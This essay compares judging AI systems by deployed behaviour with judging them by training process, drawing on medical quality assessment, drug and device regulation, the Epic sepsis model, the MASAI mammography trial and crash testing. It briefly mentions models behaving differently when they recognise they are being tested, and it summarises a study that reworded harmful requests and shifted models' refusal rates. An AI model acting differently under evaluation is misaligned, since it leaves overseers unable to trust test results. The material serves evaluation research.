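# Evaluating AI systems on deployed behaviour rather than training process

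## Judging a system by what it does or by how it was made

Evaluators of artificial intelligence (AI) systems can consider both what a system does when people use it and how its developer built it. People in medicine and industrial regulation have long argued over how much weight each kind of evidence deserves, and AI evaluators now argue over the same question.

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to adopt an AI tool that flags bleeding on head scans, and it can obtain one of two files. The first holds a year of results from another hospital, with every scan, the tool's report and what the patient turned out to have. The second is a full account of the tool's training, including which scans the developer used, who labelled them, what objective the software was trained on and which checks the developer ran before release. The results file gives an error rate, though for other patients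 and scanners. The training file might show that the developer had no scans of children, but it doesn't include an error rate.

Deployed behaviour here means what a system does on the tasks and under the conditions of real use, whether an evaluator observes it live or reproduces it from records. The training process is the data, objectives, training tasks and developer procedures that produced the system. Outcome-based evaluation means judging a product or actor by its results, while process-based evaluation means judging it by how it was made, managed or trained. A generic task is an ordinary task that users bring, rather than one a tester designs to expose a suspected fault.

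Most research on AI evaluation does not directly examine deployed behaviour. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 125 papers and recorded whether their test tasks came from real operation (a self-driving car on public roads), a representative sample of real use (a set of typical journeys) or design (a test circuit). It classed 57% of the papers as benchmarking, which means scoring systems on standardised sets of test items, and about 3% as studies of a system's real-world impact. The gap is wide, although the paper acknowledges that its selection may over-represent benchmarking.

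### Structure, process and outcome

In *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*, first published in 1966, Donabedian (2005) divided assessments of health care into three types. Outcome assessments cover recovery, restored function and survival. Process assessments cover the care itself, such as whether the doctor took a complete history, justified the diagnosis and operated competently. Structural assessments cover the setting, including equipment, staff qualifications and how the institution is run. According to Ayanian and Markel (2016), these categories still informed efforts to improve care fifty years later.

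Donabedian called outcomes the "ultimate validators" of quality but gave reasons not to rely on them alone. A death rate reflects the power of medicine, the skill of the people applying it, and everything else that affects patients. Some results take decades to appear. A poor aggregate result does not show where the fault lies. Ratings of process are less stable, because they depend on what the profession currently counts as good care, but they may show more directly whether a doctor practises medicine properly. Information about structure is concrete and accessible, but a major limitation is that the relation between structure and process or outcome is often not well established.

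An AI tool's training fits this scheme awkwardly. The closest hospital equivalent of a training dataset is a doctor's medical education, and Donabedian counted qualifications as structure. He used "process" for the handling of the individual patient, which would correspond to the steps the tool takes to turn a scan into a report, and a training file does not record those. An evaluator who relies on the training account therefore faces the limitation Donabedian attached to structure, which is that someone has to show that this sort of preparation leads to good results.

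Coglianese and Lazer classified regulation in a similar way in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). A technology-based rule applies when a firm acts, and prescribes equipment or steps. A performance-based rule applies to the output, and may cap workers' exposure to a chemical but leave the method to the firm. A management-based rule applies at the planning stage, and requires the firm to analyse its own hazards and write procedures to control them. For example, in 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to identify the hazards at each stage of processing, set limits at the critical points, monitor them and keep records. American meat inspectors had traditionally examined carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to find microbes.

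On this analysis, performance rules suit industries whose outputs government can measure cheaply, and technology rules suit industries whose firms are similar and use stable technology. Where neither condition holds, management rules become attractive, although making a plan does not guarantee a result. Massachusetts requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to draw up reduction plans, but not to carry them out. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported implementing at least some of the projects they had identified. That is encouraging, but the figure is self-reported and does not show how far toxic use fell.

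AI developers change their methods quickly, so a rule that prescribed a training technique would soon be out of date. A rule about performance could replace it only if someone can measure the outputs that matter. Counting the bleeds a diagnostic system misses is much easier than measuring a chatbot's slow effect on a user's judgement.

### Grounds for predicting future conduct

The hospital wants to know about next year's patients, but both files describe the past. Burden (2024) argues in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that evaluation is largely prediction. Whoever calls a system fit for purpose predicts that it will perform acceptably on future instances of the task. That prediction can be based on a random sample of the same cases, a theory of how the system works, or a stable competence in the system.

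Testing on a random sample requires no understanding of the system. If p(x) is the share of future cases that are of type x, and f(x) is the tool's failure rate on that type, the overall failure rate is the sum of p(x) × f(x) over all types. If the hospital draws its test cases at random from the cases it will later meet, the failure rate in the sample estimates this sum, even when nobody knows what the types are. This is a considerable advantage because nobody can test every type. As Burden points out, the number of tests needed to cover a space of tasks to a fixed degree grows exponentially with the number of ways the tasks vary. Random sampling avoids this problem, but it yields only an average, and the sample may contain no instance of a rare type on which the tool always fails.

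Distribution shift, a difference between the cases on which a system was tested and those it later handles, breaks the inference by changing p even though the tool stays the same. Suppose the tool misses 1% of bleeds on routine scans and 20% on unusual ones. It will miss just under 2% overall at a hospital where 5% of the scans with bleeds are unusual, and 6.7% at a specialist centre where 30% are. Donabedian reviewed two studies in which something similar happened to doctors caring for the families of Teamsters, members of an American trade union. The studies found almost identical overall proportions of optimal care, but medicine was rated lower in the later study than in the earlier one, and obstetrics and gynaecology higher. Ratings in the later study ranged from 31% for medicine to 100% for ophthalmology (on nine cases). The investigators attributed the fall in medicine to illnesses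 that fitted no well recognised pattern. The later gynaecological sample contained far fewer major abdominal operations than the earlier one.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is estimated performance on a broader population of similar questions. Inferring generalized accuracy from benchmark accuracy is only as sound as the claim that the fixed set resembles that population.

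A theory can predict results in cases nobody has tested. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h. Engineers expect it to withstand a crash at any lower speed because they know how velocity, acceleration and construction affect the result. Stanovsky and colleagues argue that no comparable theory exists for large language models. They took 160 harmful requests that a safe model should refuse and generated 20 variants of each, changing the formatting or the wording of the instruction but keeping the content. They put these to 11 language models and had another model judge the 35,200 replies. The safety score varied across the variants by at least 5% for most of the models, and by as much as 20% for one.

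The models were modest in size and the requests were far from generic, so the percentages do not apply to ordinary use of current systems. The experiment shows that a detail as trivial as upper or lower case can change the result, and nobody had a theory that predicted this. Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that approval based on benchmarks will falsely certify unsafe systems, which seems stronger than their evidence allows. Unexplained sensitivity to wording rules out a guarantee, but an evaluator could still estimate a failure rate from a random sample of the wordings users type. They propose something partly similar for high-risk uses: human oversight with audits tied to real-world outputs.

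A theory can also be wrong for the particular people it is applied to. Donabedian cites a finding that fixing a congenitally dislocated hip in a given position counted as good medicine for white patients but could cripple a Navajo patient who spent much of the time seated on the floor or in the saddle. An auditor who checked only the process would have approved the surgeon's work. Process-based evaluation always carries this risk, because predicting a system's behaviour from its training records requires a theory of how training affects behaviour. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, observe that choices about training data and model design are difficult to trace through to a generative system's outputs, which is one of their reasons for preferring to study behaviour in real settings.

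Stable transferable competence is an ability that persists across changes of wording, setting and time, so that success on one task predicts success on related ones. People who design licensing exams assume that candidates have it. Burden gives the example of mazes. A tester can report the percentage of test mazes that a system solved, but this figure rises if somebody adds easy mazes. Or the tester can infer the largest maze that the system reliably solves, which should stay the same whatever the mix of mazes. Such a competence is valuable because it still predicts performance after some of the changes that make a success rate unreliable.

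Donabedian asked whether doctors have an "overall capacity for goodness in medical care" or only a set of separate abilities. The evidence available to him favoured a general capacity but did not settle the question. In two studies of general practice, doctors who did well on one component of care, such as taking a history, tended to do well on the others. But the Teamster ratings differed greatly between specialties.

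There is more room for doubt with machines. Burden asks what to make of a chess program that could beat a world champion and lose to an amateur. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets two conditions for treating a strong benchmark score as evidence of a broader ability: the developer must not have trained the model on the benchmark's data, and the model must have learned the concept that the benchmark is about. Shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a spurious correlation, violates the second condition. For example, a model that reads medical scans might respond to traces of the portable scanner that staff use for the sickest patients, and do well until it is used in a hospital that scans everyone on the same machine. It is disputed whether language models that pass professional exams have the competence those exams certify in people.

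### The rule of three

Suppose that the hospital takes the results file and finds no missed bleed in it. A clean record does not imply a failure rate of zero, but it does put a ceiling on the rate. Let p be the probability that the tool fails on any one trial, and n the number of independent trials. The probability of no failure in one trial is 1 − p, and in all n trials it is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

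(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So np is about 3, and the bound is about 3/n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained this "rule of three" to surgeons, credited it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, and recommended it for n above 30. Even at n = 20, it gives an upper bound of 15%, against an exact value of 14%. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from a major vascular injury. The upper bounds ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100.

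A thousand clean trials, meaning trials without a failure, put an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. A million put it at three in a million. At that rate, a service that handled 100 million conversations a day would still produce 300 failures daily. To lower the bound to one failure a day, its evaluators would need 300 million clean trials.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. A thousand scans from forty patients count as far fewer than a thousand independent trials if the tool tends to fail on all of a patient's scans or on none. The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same, so a developer who updates the model after 900 clean trials has to restart the count unless there is good reason to think the update didn't affect the relevant behaviour. The trials must also cover the same kinds of cases as future use, under the same conditions. Donabedian noted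 that doctors may change their practice when a colleague is watching, and he regarded measuring that effect as an unsolved problem. The same worry applies to AI models, which may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness.

Evaluating a system by its behaviour also requires someone to notice its failures. Donabedian mentions a hospital where the pathologist reported uterine hyperplasia, an overgrowth of the lining of the womb, in 60 to 65% of curettages (scrapings of the womb). A re-examination put the true figure between 5 and 8%. If an evaluator trusted such records, any bound calculated from them would be worthless, however large the sample.

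Even when all this holds, the bound is an upper limit and a poor estimate of the actual risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The old agent caused about 15 per 10,000 patients. The rule of three gives a bound of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the old agent's known risk. If the two agents were equally risky, there would still be about a 78% chance of seeing no serious reactions in 167 patients, so this result hardly distinguishes them. Winkler and colleagues instead start from a prior, a probability distribution for the risk before the new data. They centre it on the old agent's rate and give a 95% chance that the new risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, their estimate of the risk falls to 0.022%, with a 95% chance that it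 is below 0.11%.

The hospital could use a training file here as evidence for the prior. But the prior for the contrast agent came from the record of a similar product in use. A training file could support a prior in the same way only if someone had shown how tools trained that way went on to behave. Without that evidence the prior is close to a guess, and when the data contain no failures, the guess strongly affects the result. Winkler and colleagues found that the 95% point for those 167 patients ranged from near zero to 1.8%, depending on which prior they used from a family meant to express ignorance.

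## Drug trials, factory inspections and medical AI

A company that wants to sell a new medicine has to give the regulator both results from patients and an account of how its factory makes the product. The results usually come from randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who receives the drug and who receives a placebo or the existing treatment. Inspectors check the factory against good manufacturing practice, a set of rules on ingredients, equipment, cleaning, testing and record-keeping.

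Random allocation lets researchers test a drug without a theory of how it works. Patients differ in age, diet, severity of illness and many things that nobody records. Chance spreads these differences across the groups, and statisticians can calculate how large an imbalance is likely to remain. If the treated group does better by more than that imbalance could plausibly explain, the drug made the difference. Some critics think drug trials depend more on causal theory than this account allows.

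But patients will take different tablets from the ones used in the trial. The manufacturer cannot test them all, because chemical analysis destroys the tablet. If 100 tablets taken at random from a batch are all sound, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of about 3% on the share of defective ones. Regulators therefore control the manufacturing process as well. In the United States, a drug made in breach of good manufacturing practice is legally adulterated, even if nobody has found anything wrong with the tablets.

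The trial estimates how often the drug fails in patients like those enrolled, and the manufacturing rules keep the drug from changing afterwards. Both are needed, because a well-run factory can make a useless drug, and even the best trial can't rule out that someone will later make the tablets from contaminated powder. Evidence about the manufacturing process helps extend the trial's result to new tablets, but that result has to come from patients.

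### What counts as a batch of software

A batch of a drug is, roughly, a quantity made in one production cycle and meant to be uniform. Copies of software do not vary as drug batches can, so a hospital can compare its file with the tested one to confirm that it has the same version.

A retrained model is closer to a new formulation of a drug than to a new batch, because it has different parameters and may handle some patients differently even if its average accuracy stays the same. Repeating the training procedure does not guarantee the same model, since neural networks trained on the same data from different starting settings can differ. Medicines made in living cells present a milder form of this problem. Laboratory tests may not reveal every effect of a change in the manufacturing process, so regulators ask the manufacturer to compare the product before and after the change, and sometimes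 to run further trials.

Medical devices built on generative AI can change without being retrained by the company that sells them. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists changes to the underlying model, the prompts, the guardrails and the user interface. The underlying model often belongs to another company, which may update it on its own schedule. The equivalent of a batch is then the whole configuration that a doctor or patient uses on a given day.

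The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission when a manufacturer makes a significant change to a medical device. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer seek permission for changes in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain and test, states the results an update must achieve, and assesses the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer needs no new submission for updates that fall within the plan and pass its tests. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, dates the first such plans to 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

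A retrained model counts as the same product if the type of change was agreed and the new version passes agreed tests. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, this is a management-based rule that includes a performance test. It seems a sensible way to handle retraining, but it depends heavily on the tests. If a disease is mislabelled in the test data, each update can repeat the error and still pass. An update may also pass tests on stored cases without evidence that patients fare better.

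### Proven accuracy and explanation

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that doctors often don't understand why their treatments work. If he is right, process-based evaluation is harder to defend. He was writing about deep learning, in which software adjusts the weights of a large network until its outputs match labelled examples. The resulting model may be very accurate, but even its designers may be unable to follow how it reaches a conclusion. Some commentators held that doctors should instead use a simpler system that they could understand, even if it was less accurate.

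London traced this demand to the Greek idea of a *techne*, a craft whose practitioners know why their methods succeed. Structural engineers fit the idea well, since they can calculate what load a bridge will bear and explain the calculation. Doctors, however, prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing the mechanism, and after half a century of using lithium they are still uncertain why it steadies mood. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved for any use, which suggests that an untested rationale, even a plausible one, is weak evidence that a drug will succeed.

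In his more troubling cases, doctors trusted the theory. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. It took a series of clinical trials to show that this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. The investigators stopped the trial early because these people had more lung cancer and more deaths than the control group.

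London also pointed out that clinical judgement is itself opaque. A doctor adjusts treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses by weighing associations that colleagues cannot inspect. He concluded that regulators should demand careful testing and confine each system to the tasks it has been validated for, and that they should not favour a less accurate system merely because it is easier to understand.

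The best-known counterexample is a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and ranked patients with asthma as lower risk than the general population. In the hospital records they died less often, because hospitals typically admitted them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the scores to decide whom to send home, it would have endangered patients with asthma. The researchers preferred less accurate, more transparent models, in which they could correct the weight given to asthma. London replied that the network correctly predicted the risk of death under standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different decision, for which nobody had validated it.

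That reply is correct, but it leaves a role for process-based evaluation. A test on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the prediction about asthma. Knowing how those hospitals had treated the patients in the training data would reveal the danger before anyone was hurt, whereas a trial might reveal it only by harming patients. London himself wanted developers to match their data to the decision a system would inform. He argues against accepting an explanation in place of a test, and his argument applies equally to accepting a training file in place of one.

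Philosophers who defend interpretability have also objected that an accurate diagnosis helps a patient only if the doctor understands it, believes it and acts on it, so a less accurate system that doctors can interpret might lead to better health. An evaluator could settle this for a particular system by comparing patients' outcomes. London also asked for such comparisons, in trials of each system against the standard of care.

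### The proposal to regulate by patient outcomes

In January 2024 John Ayers and colleagues at the University of California San Diego proposed, in the medical journal *JAMA*, that regulators make such comparisons compulsory. DHInsights' *What role should patient outcomes play in AI regulation?* (2024) reports that a company would have to show that its tool makes a clinically important difference to patients before selling it. The evidence would come from rigorous studies, such as randomised trials, of how patients "feel, function, or survive". In return, regulators would stop prescribing technical requirements.

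Ayers and colleagues made the proposal in response to President Biden's executive order on AI, which they read as a set of demands about process. Developers of large models might have to register their code, undergo tests chosen by regulators and report modifications, but none of this would show whether patients benefited. As an alternative, they sketched a trial of conversational agents for people with heart failure, whose health depends strongly on keeping to a care plan. Researchers would give one group standard care and another the same care plus the agent, then compare deaths or use of acute care.

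Their example of what happens without such a rule was the sepsis model sold by Epic Systems, an American company whose software stores hospitals' patient records.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The software calculated a score for each patient every 15 minutes, and a high score could trigger an alert to staff.

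Studies of such models usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A hospital has to choose the score at which an alert goes out. With a low threshold it catches most cases of sepsis but also flags many patients who don't have it. For each possible threshold, one can plot the share of sepsis cases caught (the sensitivity) against the share of other patients falsely flagged, and the points form a curve. If S₁ is the score of a randomly chosen patient with sepsis and S₀ that of a randomly chosen patient without it, the area under the curve is:

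AUROC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀)

That is the probability that the model ranks the two patients correctly, with ties counting as half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan's hospitals in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They compared the model's scores with whether patients developed sepsis in 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of these, and the model's AUROC was 0.63. Epic had published no single AUROC, but it had given a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*.

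AUROC does not depend on how common sepsis is, so it does not show how many alerts would be false. At the threshold in the Michigan study, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18% of the total, but missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. It caught the other 843, so about one in eight hospitalisations with an alert involved sepsis. Alerts might have helped in only 183 sepsis cases (7%), where the model flagged a patient to whom doctors had not given timely antibiotics.

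In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the investigators said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. But the investigators thought the billing codes Epic had used to identify sepsis were too imprecise about when the illness began. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and when an order raises the score, the score partly reflects what the doctor already suspects. A hospital could have foreseen trouble in 2018 just from the model's inputs and Epic's definition of sepsis, but it would have needed patients' records to learn that the AUROC was 0.63.

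Michigan's figure also did not apply to every hospital. The meta-analysis pooled studies covering 922,754 patients or encounters and found an AUROC of 0.65, with a heterogeneity index of 99.7%, meaning that chance explained almost none of the variation between results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports published values from 0.47 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at centres with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. This is the distribution shift of the earlier hospital example on a national scale. It also counts against a simple version of the patient-outcome proposal, because a successful trial in one hospital might have misled another.

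These results belong to the first version of the model. Epic released a second in 2022, built with a different statistical method and adjusted to each site's historical records. Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters, 7,401 of them involving sepsis, in four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original, which ran silently in the background. Epic's own figures for the new version were 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the test supported the developer's claim.

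False alerts remained a problem. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis. Staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that appeared within the next 12 hours. The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, for whom Epic does not consider the scores reliable. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught closer to 42% of all cases there.

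The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could have flooded its staff with alerts or missed most of its cases. As with separate batches of a product, a test at one site could not stand in for a test at another. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore advise every hospital to validate the model on its own patients.

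A system in use can affect the data used to evaluate it. The investigators counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert might prompt a doctor to order them. The alert would then help to produce the evidence that it was correct. The rate of sepsis stayed close to its historical level at all four sites, which is somewhat reassuring. But the data would not include cases that nobody recognised or treated. The study was also not designed to test whether the alerts saved lives, so it would not have met the standard that Ayers and colleagues proposed.

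### The MASAI mammography trial

Researchers in Sweden have run a study much closer to a drug trial. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women either to that practice or to reading supported by a commercial AI system. The software marked suspicious findings for the radiologists and gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

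According to earlier reports from the trial, summarised in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, radiologists detected 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group, and their reading workload fell by 44%. The extra detections were encouraging but hard to interpret, because screening also finds cancers that would never have caused harm. The investigators therefore chose interval cancers as their main outcome. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They tend to be aggressive, and include cancers that radiologists missed.

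Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The AI-supported group had 82 interval cancers (1.55 per 1,000 women) and the control group had 93 (1.76 per 1,000). The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The data are therefore compatible with a rate under AI support anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher.

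Despite AusDoc's headline, the trial did not establish that AI "cuts" interval cancers by 12%, since a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The investigators designed the trial to show non-inferiority, meaning that AI support was not worse by more than a margin they set beforehand at 20%. The upper limit of the confidence interval was 18%, just inside that margin. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and the share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups. For a health service short of radiologists this is a strong result, because AI support can save nearly half the reading work without a large rise in missed cancers.

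None of this requires knowing how the company trained its software, but the result depends on the version tested, the rule for assigning readers and the Swedish practice that the investigators used for comparison. In a country where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, the software would have less work to save and would be compared with a different standard of care.

### Cost, delay and slow outcomes

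Trials of this kind are expensive, and the expense rises steeply when the outcome is rare. Suppose the true interval cancer rates were exactly those observed in MASAI, p₁ = 0.00176 and p₂ = 0.00155. A standard approximation for the number of women needed in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, is:

n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives about 590,000 women per group, eleven times as many as MASAI had. Few companies could pay for a trial that size. Ayers and colleagues recognise that their proposal could be a "significant lift" for the industry and may not be necessary for every use, according to UC San Diego's *Paper Calls for Patient-First Regulation of AI in Healthcare*. Trials are less of a burden when investigators can build them into an existing service, as the MASAI team did with Sweden's screening programme. A trial designed to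 show that a tool is no worse than current practice can be much smaller if the tool has some other advantage, such as saving labour.

Delay is harder to avoid. Almost five years passed between MASAI's first participant and its final results, and a developer might replace its software several times in that period. If each new version needed a fresh trial, no result would ever apply to the product on sale. An evaluator could instead run the new software on the trial's stored mammograms, where the later cancers are already known, and check that it does at least as well as the trial version. A change control plan could reasonably include this test, but it would not show whether radiologists had become less attentive when reading with the new software.

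Some outcomes take longer to appear than any regulator will wait. Screening is meant to prevent deaths from breast cancer, but even MASAI's two years of follow-up were too short to measure those deaths well. Investigators use interval cancers instead because they appear sooner and plausibly predict deaths. That link, however, is medical theory of the sort that London warned against trusting without a test. The patient-outcome proposal therefore still needs some theory when the outcome that matters is far off, though much less than an inference from training data would.

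Measurement needs to continue after approval because hospitals vary and no single trial can cover them all. Angus, Khera and colleagues, including London, favoured this kind of work in *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (2025), a report from a *JAMA* summit. According to Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight*, the summit report's main recommendations included wider FDA oversight and new tools for measuring effectiveness in clinical settings.

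### The FDA's inquiry into performance in real use

The FDA had opened an inquiry into that measurement on 30 September 2025. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) observed that manufacturers test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave in a changing clinic. It said that distribution shift, users' behaviour and changes to clinical guidelines can all affect performance. The agency asked which measures hospitals and companies already use, where they get their data, what fall in performance leads them to investigate, and how they respond. It took comments until 1 December 2025 and stressed that the document was not guidance and proposed no change of policy.

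A year later, the FDA does not appear to have published a response to those comments. Related work has moved slowly. In January 2025 the agency had issued draft guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life, which, as HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* reports, advised manufacturers to have a plan for monitoring performance after release. MedTech Dive (2026) reported in April that Michelle Tarver, the director of the FDA's device centre, still planned to issue a final version. Tarver also said that developers must train their algorithms on data that reflect the intended patients and should validate them in those patients. The FDA thus wants evidence of both kinds, as it does for drugs. (The EU has written requirements of both kinds into law for high-risk AI systems.)

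The device centre's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, asks the public for views on a form of assessment modelled on the training and licensing of doctors. A device would first undergo benchmark tests and then clinical confirmation, which could range from a review of past patients' data to a prospective study. The centre is also considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty", as MedTech Dive quotes it, in return for closer monitoring once a device is on sale.

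This would give deployed behaviour far more weight in approval than it has now. It would also expose patients to uncertainty while the evidence accumulated, so a lot would depend on whether the monitoring took place and whether anyone acted on it. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the device centre has suggested such a trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Lenz adds that current quality rules require fresh verification when a manufacturer changes the design, whereas a generative system's performance may drift without any distinct change. The paper suggests repeating the benchmarks periodically and having clinicians review samples of output. Covington observes that it does not specify how much evidence a device at each level of risk would need.

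Comments on the discussion paper were due by 19 October 2026. More than 500 arrived, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and their advice conflicted. Earlier that month, the FDA had named AI among its priorities for guidance in the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

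## Crash tests and diesel emissions tests

Car safety ratings rely on very few tests. A laboratory may crash a single car of a given model, and buyers assume the result applies to every other car of that model and to kinds of crashes that nobody has tested. Engineers can work with a sample of one, which would be worthless in a drug trial, because they understand how a car's structure behaves in a collision.

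### Mechanics and deep learning

An engineer can extend the result of a crash test at 100 km/h to lower speeds because the energy to absorb is

E = ½mv²

where m is the car's mass and v its speed. At 50 km/h there is a quarter as much. Mechanics also shows which differences between crashes are irrelevant, such as the colour of the paint. Without that knowledge, nobody could say which untested crashes a test covers.

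Stanovsky and colleagues see no such theory for deep learning. The first version of their paper, from January 2025, illustrates the danger with a children's toy whose model learns that dangerous requests contain the word "help". If the dangerous requests in a safety test also contain that word, the toy passes. A child who makes the same request without that word may still get an answer, and the developer has no theory that would predict this from the test score.

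They would make human oversight compulsory in high-risk uses, such as medical devices or border control, however well a system scored. For other uses, they would rely on warning labels like those on cigarette packets. They expect critics to reply that drugs and cars are uncertain too. They answer that when those products cause harm, scientists correct the causal theory and regulators adjust the rules, whereas deep learning has no theory to correct.

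### Random samples of real use

The argument works better against a fixed set of test questions than against a random sample of real use. Suppose that 10% of the dangerous requests children make to the toy lack the word "help", and that the toy answers every request that lacks it. A tester who draws 50 dangerous requests at random has a 99.5% chance of including at least one of these and seeing the toy fail, even without having thought about the word. Stanovsky and colleagues say that the lack of interpretability hinders representative sampling. That is true when a tester picks typical cases by judgement, which requires knowing which features matter, but a random draw does not require that knowledge.

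Sampling real use has limits. If only one dangerous request in 10,000 lacks the word, a random sample of 300 has a 97% chance of containing none. The sample also covers only the kind of use it came from. If the company begins selling the toy to teenagers, who may phrase their requests differently, the old failure rate no longer applies. An engineer can draw some conclusions about a speed nobody has tested, but sampling gives no comparable way to extend a result to new users. A regulator who must decide before release has no real use to sample. Conversations with an earlier product can be used instead, as in OpenAI's forecasts for new models, if users keep asking for similar things.

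Stanovsky and colleagues also considered benchmarks built from users' requests, but objected that developers would overfit to them. Suppose the standard is no failures in 300 trials, and every version of a model fails 1% of the time. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing. If the developer tries 20 versions and their results are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass by luck. This is a good objection, but the tester can address it by testing the chosen version on a fresh random sample, where its chance of passing is 5% again. This takes a lot of work if people have to write each new set of questions, and much less if the product is already in use.

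One of the paper's four authors has since helped to develop a form of certification by sampling. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a public authority first set an acceptable failure probability and define the inputs on which the system will operate. A tester with black-box access, meaning access to inputs and outputs but not to the weights or training data, then estimates the failure rate. The tester draws inputs at random, makes many small random changes to each, and records the network's confidence in its strongest wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, sometimes after a mathematical transformation, the tester can calculate how often such a change would cause an error. The average over all the inputs drawn is the estimate for that category of output. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error that comes from drawing only n inputs:

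P(|sample average − true average| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

To be 95% sure that this error is below one percentage point, the tester needs about 18,400 inputs.

The method came within 1% of the exact answer on small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, where an exact calculation is feasible. Levy and Perl acknowledge that its reliability depends on how the tester samples, and that the scores do not always follow a normal distribution, for example when language models receive text with random typing errors. The certificate would also not cover deliberate attacks.

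Levy and Perl take their numerical standard from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. Sampling alone could hardly establish such a rate, since by the rule of three it would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Aviation therefore also relies heavily on process, and its standards require a traceable record of how engineers developed the software.

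### The small overlap crash test

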